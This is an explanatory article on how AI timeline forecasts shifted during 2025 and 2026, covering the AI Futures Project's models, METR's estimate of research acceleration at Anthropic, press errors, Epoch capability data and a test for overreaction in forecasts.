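In August, Lifland gave even odds of an Automated Coder (AC) by January 2030. Less than three months later, in November, he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. An SAR is harder to achieve because, unlike an AC, it has to choose research directions well, so his forecast moved by more than the difference between the two dates.

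### A slower model in December 2025

In late December 2025 the project replaced the two methods behind *AI 2027* with a single model that covers progress from the coding agents of the time to superintelligence. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old methods had. The project attributed a large part of the difference to assuming a smaller AI-driven speedup in AI research before coding was fully automated.

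The assumption has a large effect because AI that speeds up research lets researchers build better AI sooner, which speeds up research further. In Lifland's version of the old model, removing this speedup had moved one median four years later, so reducing it could plausibly account for much of the new delay. The project had also lowered its estimate of how much AI tools were helping programmers in early 2025, which probably made large early speedups look less likely. None of this was evidence that the gains from reinforcement learning were running out.

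The authors' own forecasts moved less than the model's did. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (TED-AI) was 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August, about 2030 in November and December 2030 in January 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's record of these forecasts, he largely agreed in August with Greenblatt, who had just lengthened his timeline, and said in November that events were going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. If 2028 and 2030 are read as the middle of those years, his median moved back about two and a half years in total, and about two of those years came before the project published its new model, so doubts like Greenblatt's about reinforcement learning probably affected his date more than the model did.

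Lifland relied more on the model. He moved his AGI median from 2033 to 2035 in November after seeing its early results. His coding forecast changed less, because his April 2025 median for a Superhuman Coder was 2030, already later than the old model's. By January 2026 his median for an AC, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032. That was a delay of a year and a half or somewhat more.

His own date for an AC was about a year and a half later than the new model's, and his date for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the second stage too slow because it left out AI's help with designing better chips and automating the rest of the economy.

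### What the newspapers confused

Newspapers reported the new model as a dramatic retreat. The AI Futures Project objected to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. The errors included confusing modes with medians. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror also implied that the project's authors had been confident about 2027.

Four of the papers also mistakenly presented the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site opened with Lifland's settings. The two men's January medians for an AC were more than two years apart, so this mistake alone could make a modest change of mind look like a reversal.

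The date on the website wasn't Lifland's median either, because it was the model's output with every input set to its median value. That can differ a good deal from the median of the model's outputs. Suppose automation needs two independent advances, each with a median wait of five years. Setting both waits to their medians gives automation in five years. But the chance that both arrive within five years is ½ × ½ = 25%, so the median wait for automation is longer.

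The project accepted some responsibility because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years. It changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

### How fast events followed AI 2027

The project could also use the scenario to forecast without relying on the new model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated how fast real events were progressing compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% would mean that events were on schedule, and 50% that they were taking twice as long.

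| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 4% faster than that path |
| Speedup of AI research, end of 2025 | Well above its starting level | About the level the story started from |

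The AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, but the group considered those figures less informative. Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 also held up, such as AI assistants that could book things for people but struggled to find regular users.

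The speedup of AI research was much further behind than the other measures, which the average does not show. The later part of *AI 2027* depends on that speedup, whereas revenue and data centres can grow without it. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario, so by their new estimate it had only just reached the level they originally thought it started at.

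Dividing the number of months from April 2025 to an event in the story by the pace gives the number of months after April 2025 that the event would happen. In the story, AI automates coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months in, and reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months in.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
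| 75% | August 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |

The AI Futures Project adjusted these dates because it expected growth in training computation and companies' research staff to slow. With that adjustment, a 65% pace gave mid-2028 for coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

By July new data had raised the AI Futures Project's estimate to about 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase came from a change of method. The August calculation left out the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, probably including the missed SWE-bench prediction. It also counted the speedup from public models separately from the speedup inside companies.

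*AI 2027* was less accurate about mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as it does in the story, and the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that the story gives its leading company. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how many Americans would name AI as a major problem. However, the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story.

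### April 2026: a faster trend and a lower threshold

By April 2026 the AI Futures Project was moving its dates earlier, mostly because of new evidence. METR had revised its time horizon measurements, making progress since 2024 look faster, and the newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

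After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years of human work to one. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the change moves the forecast about six months earlier.

A plain exponential shows how the two changes compare. The best model's 80% horizon in mid-April was about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the wait for an AC is:

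| Horizon an AC needs | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (12 doublings) | 66 months | 48 months |
| 1 year (10.4 doublings) | 57 months | 42 months |

The faster doubling time shortens the timeline by 15 to 18 months and the lower threshold by six to nine. The total, about two years, is more than the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's median actually moved. This is expected because the doublings on his own curve get shorter, so the last ones already take less time.

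The change to the threshold is weaker evidence than the change to the doubling time. METR can check whether the doubling time is four months, but nobody can check what horizon an AC needs until one exists. Opus 4.6 also affected the forecast twice, as a point on METR's trend and as the reason for lowering the threshold. Using it twice is legitimate if the model was more useful than its horizon suggested, but it gave a single impressive release a large effect on the forecast.

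The AI Futures Project found support outside METR's data. Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold each year. Some researchers at AI companies also still expected automated AI research sooner than the project did. The project gave their views a little weight, reasoning that if nobody inside the companies had expected an automated coder (AC) by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

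### August 2026: coding uplift and revenue

The forecast still depended on a horizon that nobody knew how to choose. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when an AC would arrive, and gave most weight to one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, the extra output that AI provides. If that quantity doubles every *D* months, the wait for an AC is

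*D* × log₂ [(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028.

| Setting changed | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
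|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.5 | 5.2 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | spring 2030 |

The table shows why the AI Futures Project preferred uplift to time horizons. The full model's uplift estimate for an AC was 32, and using it instead of 20 delays the date by only about four months. By contrast, Kokotajlo was unsure whether an AC needs a time horizon of a month or a century, a range of more than ten doublings.

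The uncertainty is now about how much uplift AI already provides. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Responses to Anthropic's April staff survey averaged 4. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Kokotajlo chose 2 as a compromise.

The doubling time rests on weaker evidence. Reported uplift at Anthropic went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. But the second survey was about Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argues that employees who always exaggerate by the same amount would still report the right growth rate, but it is hard to know whether the exaggeration stayed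 constant. The two surveys also used different averages, and the earlier one covered only heavy users of Claude Code. If the earlier 1.25 was right but the true April figure was 1.75, Greenblatt's published estimate for research engineers, the doubling time was 4.4 months. Kokotajlo's five-month estimate already allows for this sort of doubt.

The other new method related the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The authors extended that relationship and guessed what a company would be earning when it first had an AC. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also rises when a company moves chips from research to serving customers or raises its prices.

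All three methods gave similar dates for an AC. This surprised Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. The agreement deserves only modest weight, since the same people chose the inputs for all three methods after seeing the same year of rapid progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for it.

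Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 is six months earlier than the simple calculation gives. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI gets closer to automating every coding task, and AI's help with research makes capabilities grow faster. He then took off one more month because of the pace of *AI 2027*. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster at the project, gave a forecast for the first time.

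| August 2026 forecast for an AC | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' earliest plausible dates were within five months of each other, but their latest were forty years apart. Much of the disagreement was about how far to trust the model. Halstead thought its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data, but by less than in 2025 because the new model had been tested more.

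The forecasting model also now allowed for the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very sudden progress after an AC less likely. After early results from a firm called P-Zero Research, Lifland assumed slightly faster growth in research taste, which had the opposite effect. Halstead reported that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on the firm's tests of research taste, though only on tasks whose results could be checked. If that ability carries over to open-ended research, an SAR should follow an AC fairly quickly.

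### November 2026: METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The August forecasts were out of date within three months. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team inside Anthropic interviewed staff and examined internal data on models, computing power and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

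According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that the unreleased internal models make this reading hard to sustain.

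METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with the rest due to other causes. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. One simple way to get close to this is to take 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires a much larger speedup of research staff, because progress also depends on chips. Under the formula Greenblatt used in April, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast. He estimated that month that they were working 1.55 times as fast. If both figures are right, the staff speedup minus 1 rose from 0.55 to 2.7 in seven months, doubling about every three months instead of Kokotajlo's five.

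In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gave a still higher estimate. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Using a formula much like Greenblatt's, she calculated that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace. Fast progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She settled on about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

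Lifland and colleagues had not expected so large a speedup. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up research by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The November figure was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February research speedup had been the measure furthest behind that scenario.

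### From a speedup to a date

The authors tried several ways of turning METR's estimate into a date for an SAR.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
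| A simple model by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought | some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods leave out further speedup from automation, and including it would bring their dates forward. But the methods are less independent than they look, because most extrapolate from the same year of data from the same company. Davidson's model also assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

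The last method ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that reached 1.7.

This procedure treats the speedup of 1.7 as a known fact, although the model had given it a very low probability. If that probability was 4%, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with such a speedup as without it to raise the probability to 50%. Findings that were only ten times as likely would raise it to 29%. The surprise could instead mean that the model is faulty and its 4% should carry little weight, but then the simulations that survive the filter also come from a faulty model. The AI Futures Project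 looked for such a fault and reached no firm conclusion.

Their own forecasts were more cautious than the filtered model's. All of them expected an SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

### How much the public evidence supports

Outsiders can check little of this and have to take the 80% figure on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and said it did so to avoid helping competitors. METR says the removals covered most of the evidence it had found most informative, including its main reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration.

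There are some reasons for that trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz observes that its team had not expected a large acceleration. Anthropic also said in the filing for its stock market listing that it might soon cross its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as AI doubling the earlier rate of progress. Companies can be sued for false statements in such a filing, though a company selling shares also has reason to sound impressive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

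The public numbers alone are less dramatic. METR's estimate on the index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that the lower number could mean Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its models are less closely fitted to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI is multiplying the pace by only about 1.3. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so whether the result is astonishing or near the top of an informed forecast depends on which models are included.

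*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the update. Tadepalli had at first written in support of METR's findings. METR had concluded that faster growth in training computation was not a large part of the explanation, but it had not ruled out an increase in chips used for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the usual number of those chips would raise overall progress by 24% with no extra help from AI. Staff would then need to be sped up by a factor of 3, rather than 5.3, to double overall progress. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more chips once its researchers could make better use of them. This is a sensible guess about what the company did, but Tadepalli had no data on it.

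The reported speedup is also suspect. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff had said that the newest model made them 12 times as fast. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its chips for experiments, than give up AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. The total speedup from AI must be larger, because GPT-5.2 already helps with coding, but that difference in baseline doesn't easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

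Records of work inside other companies also suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of METR's 80% time horizon with the length of real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each. Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. These comparisons don't cover Anthropic, but Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind's public models caught up with the leaders in 2026, which would be surprising if AI helped research at Anthropic as decisively as METR's report suggests.

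The step from an SAR to TED-AI needs a different kind of evidence. METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research, and its findings don't show whether AI will struggle with work outside that field, where data are scarce and results are hard to check. The project's model, however, treats the step mostly as more AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

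Mowshowitz thought the project had moved in the right direction but a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He said that, without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought anyone astonished by METR's report should have changed their mind months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration all along.

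## Why the forecasts swung and whose were accurate

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried twice in 2026 to explain why AI timelines kept changing. In January he explained why they had lengthened, but they were already shortening by the time he published. In July he called that episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Across both accounts, he attributed the swings partly to new evidence about AI and partly to mood. Some forecasters had also changed their methods or definitions, which can change a forecast without any new evidence about AI.

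### The January explanation

The 80,000 Hours account from January attributed the change in forecasts mostly to disappointing evidence about reasoning models. The models' skill had not spread to messy work, and Ord's analyses suggested that longer thinking and more reinforcement learning would soon cost too much. Some older worries had also returned. One was that AI looked better in demonstrations than in workplaces. As Patel put it, models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Another was that AI companies do a lot besides writing software, so even free and instant code might speed up their research only modestly.

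The timing only partly fits this explanation. The Metaculus median slipped by 27 months between February and August 2025, but Patel's essay on continual learning came out in June, and Ord's analyses came out in October, too late to have started the slip. These arguments may have caused much of the later slip, and they may also have expressed doubts that forecasters already had.

Wiblin was not very confident in the explanation either. Companies had scaled up pretraining until the returns diminished, then training from human feedback, then reasoning. Each method ran into problems, but progress continued because the companies found something else to scale. A forecaster who sees one method weakening therefore has to guess whether another is coming, and outsiders have little information on which to base that guess.

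In a February addendum, Wiblin attributed more of the swing to mood. He wrote that discussion of AI goes through booms and busts, and that it had probably become too calm by October 2025 and was probably too excited by February. He expected the change in mood to be larger than the change in what AI could do.

He also suggested that steady progress could cause sudden excitement if agents had just become reliable enough to be worth using. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, and one that does so 99.7% of the time finishes 74%. A programmer might hand work to the second agent but not the first, although their accuracy per step differs by only 0.7 percentage points.

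### What had changed by July

By July, Wiblin had withdrawn much of the argument about the cost of longer thinking and shortened his timeline to AGI by about a year. His view of when AI might fully automate AI research had changed as follows.

| Wiblin's reaction to full automation in that year | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be shocked | 2027 | 2026 |
| Can imagine it | 2028 | 2027 |
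| Finds it plausible | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 |

Useful coding agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed. Revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, Anthropic was reporting that AI sped up its research, and Mythos had put capabilities about three months ahead of schedule. The fifth reason was the lower cost of longer thinking. METR's time horizon did not change his forecast, because it had kept growing at the pace he expected. AI's poor results at running businesses shifted his forecast in the other direction, and he called them perhaps his only major negative update of the year.

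The revenue figures are the hardest to attribute to mood. Over about five and a half months, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of 8,400% a year. At that pace it would equal the world's present GDP in early 2028, so the growth cannot last, but customers were clearly finding the product useful. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so it was not winning customers by selling at a loss. The rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December, although the price of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year over the previous decade.

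The evidence of faster research was weaker. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged, and that each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. It also found that when its researchers had taken a wrong direction, Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, Mythos did better only 20% of the time. AI judged the results in both cases. In the two months after Mythos, Anthropic's models went back to improving at about their earlier rate, even though its staff were using Mythos. Wiblin thought this evidence was consistent with a large speedup in 2027 or 2028 but did not establish that there would be one.

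Two of these cautious judgements were soon out of date. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Even allowing for the objections to it, that estimate is stronger evidence than anything Wiblin had in July. He had also been slightly surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics, but three months later it had solved hundreds of open problems.

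Wiblin's best explanation for the coding agents was that scaling and reinforcement learning had worked again. If he is right, reasoning training contributed heavily to the third move as well as the first two. Forecasters had doubted that it would keep producing gains, and then it produced agents that programmers wanted to use. Reasoning training was not the only cause, since Mythos's jump probably came from a bigger pretraining run.

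He still thought AGI might not come until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how many of human researchers' skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without them. If an AI company replaced all its staff with AI, a shortage of chips might mean that progress only doubled in speed, or it might speed up ten or twenty times. Informed people who agree about everything that happened in 2026 can still disagree about these questions and forecast dates 20 years apart.

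### How much came from new methods and definitions

Changes of method explain much of the shift in Lifland's dates in 2025. They explain much less of the shift in Kokotajlo's, because most of his move to later dates came before the new model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder, which accounted for perhaps a third of the change in his date.

Definitions matter most on Manifold, where traders argued about what would count as AGI. But the Metaculus question kept the same conditions throughout, and its median still moved later and then earlier, like the others. Greenblatt also kept one definition, and his forecasts moved the same way. A common cause must have moved them. It could have been evidence or mood, which are hard to separate because forecasters read each other's work.

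### Measured progress during the swings

If mood drove the swings in forecasts, the forecast dates should have moved in ways that measured progress in AI does not explain. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rough way to check this. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

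| Date | Metaculus median for general AI | Best ECI score so far | Epoch AI's trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | 142.7 | 141.2 |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 142.7 | 143.6 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 150.3 | 153.2 |
| Mid-January 2026 | November 2033 | 155.1 | 156.3 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 158.6 | 158.6 |

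The best score rose by 12.4 points during 2025, about twice the pace of models without reasoning. The median slipped most between February and August, while the score rose by more than seven points in less than six months. Although GPT-5 caused disappointment, its score was almost exactly on the trend line.

The best score stalled only once, rising by 0.3 points between early August and mid-November and then by almost five points in less than a month. Karpathy gave his ten-year estimate for useful agents during that stall. The steep fall in the median in early 2025 is also easier to explain than it looks from the table, because OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April, when it scored 147.1.

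The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, so "twice as fast" partly reflects the choice of scale. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the acceleration at 90% on the ECI but only 40% on METR's time horizon. It also dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, so reasoning models may not be the only cause.

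Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of progress. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and maths, where reinforcement learning works best, so a forecaster could accept the acceleration and still doubt that AI was improving faster at other tasks.

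### Overreaction or reasonable doubt

One interpretation is that AI improved steadily while opinion swung back and forth, so at least one of the swings was an overreaction. Another is that forecasters in 2025 had good reason to doubt that a new trend would last. They had less than a year of data, and Ord's arguments gave a plausible reason to expect a one-time gain.

The scores show roughly how long that doubt was reasonable. Starting from o1's score in December 2024, the old pace of 6 points a year and the new pace of 14 lead to these predictions:

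| Model | Old pace | New pace | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 146.5 | 151.6 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 148.6 | 156.4 | 155.1 |

In August the evidence favored the new pace, but not overwhelmingly, because o1's own score is uncertain by a point or two. By December the evidence was much stronger. Epoch AI's first analysis of the acceleration included models released as late as 17 December, so it could not have been available earlier. Forecasters began shortening their timelines within weeks, about when they should have if they were waiting to see whether the trend would last.

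Doubt about the trend explains why forecasters did not shorten their timelines further in 2025, but it does not by itself explain why they lengthened them. Some had expected faster progress than a steady trend would bring. Greenblatt had given extra weight to a leap from reinforcement learning, and he was right to remove it when no leap came, even though progress stayed fast. The Metaculus median in February 2025 may have reflected a similar expectation. If so, the short timelines of that winter were more of an outlier than the longer ones that followed.

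### A test for changing one's mind too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, give a way to test for overreaction without knowing what evidence a forecaster saw. It applies to the probability *p* of a fixed event, such as AGI arriving before 2028. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero when the answer is certain. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster, the two must balance on average:

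expected movement = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

The reason takes one line of algebra. If the forecast goes from *p* to *q*, then

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A rational forecaster who expected their own forecast to rise or fall would already have changed it. The average of *p* − *q* is therefore zero, and so is the right-hand side.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. Half the time the first coin is tails and the chance drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

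Every such event eventually happens or doesn't, so the uncertainty ends at zero. The starting value of *p*(1 − *p*) is therefore the total movement to expect, on average, over the life of the question. In February 2025 Manifold traders gave AGI before 2028 a 47% chance, which made the expected movement 0.47 × 0.53 ≈ 0.25. If the price had fallen by 20 points and then fully recovered, the movement would have been 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, about a third of that. The price actually fell to 15% by October, a movement of 0.32² ≈ 0.10. Uncertainty fell by 0.12 over the same period, so there was no excess movement.

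A single forecast cannot settle whether the forecaster was rational, because the budget is only an average. Suppose a rational forecaster starts at 50% and receives two independent signals, each right 75% of the time. In three cases out of eight, the signals disagree, and the forecast moves 25 points and then returns to 50%. In the 2019 working paper version of the same article, Augenblick and Rabin proved that a movement of 2.69 is enough to reject rationality with 95% confidence from one forecast that starts at 50%. Their simulations suggested a limit nearer 1.31, but even that would take about sixteen round trips of 20 points.

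This test does not work for median dates because they have no fixed limits. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, which gives a scale for judging its movements. For quantities without such limits, the working paper shows that large swings in expected values can be normal for a rational person under some kinds of uncertainty. A median date also moves later as time passes without the event, and a small change in probability can move it by years. On Metaculus in late October 2025, the two years after the median held only about four percentage points of probability, so a shift of that size could have moved the median by two years.

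Metaculus's published quartiles allow a rough conversion of its forecast dates into probabilities. If the probability is spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median, the chance of general AI by April 2030 was about 40% in December 2024, 50% in February 2025, 38% in August and 33% in October. The latest reading implies about 45%. Measured as the sum of squared changes in probability, the swing in dates was a movement of about 0.04, compared with a starting uncertainty, p(1 − p), of 0.24. Greenblatt's published probabilities of full automation by the start of 2029 moved even less, by about 0.02 compared with a starting uncertainty of 0.19.

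These forecasters ended up about as uncertain as they began, which is a sign of excess movement, but conflicting evidence can have the same effect. The amount of movement is also small. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 75 questions that each moved as much as the Metaculus one. Because AI forecasts tend to move together, 75 of them would contain much less information than 75 unrelated questions.

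Research on other subjects suggests that some overreaction is likely. In the working paper, more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on a large sports betting market showed no clear excess movement once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. If AI forecasters are like the geopolitical ones, overreaction made the swings larger but did not cause most of them.

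*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A disappointing launch is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, while a year of scores on a faster trend is much stronger evidence. Forecasters may have made both mistakes in 2025, by overreacting to GPT-5's reception and underreacting to the faster trend.

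### Todd's scoring

In October 2026 Todd checked forecasts from the previous 18 months against what had happened. Most groups had underestimated AI, as in the LEAP results. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggested that when they predict something within six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

Amodei's prediction that AI would soon be writing 90% of code fits only the slow end of this rule. More than a year after he made it, Claude was writing 80% of the code Anthropic merged, still short of the 90% he predicted.

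Todd also scored the forecasts that he had made himself on the LEAP panel.

| Question | Todd's forecast | Other forecasters | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | Mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 14% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | About 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
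| Work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $90 billion (superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic only) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

The first two were much too low, and Todd counts the other three as within the ranges he gave. Only the revenue forecast may prove too high. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, projected that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

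Todd's explanation for his misses supports the view that forecasters had honest doubts about the new trend. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fade, so he often forecast something halfway between, but the faster progress continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can start rising quickly much sooner than it seems. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts then became more accurate.

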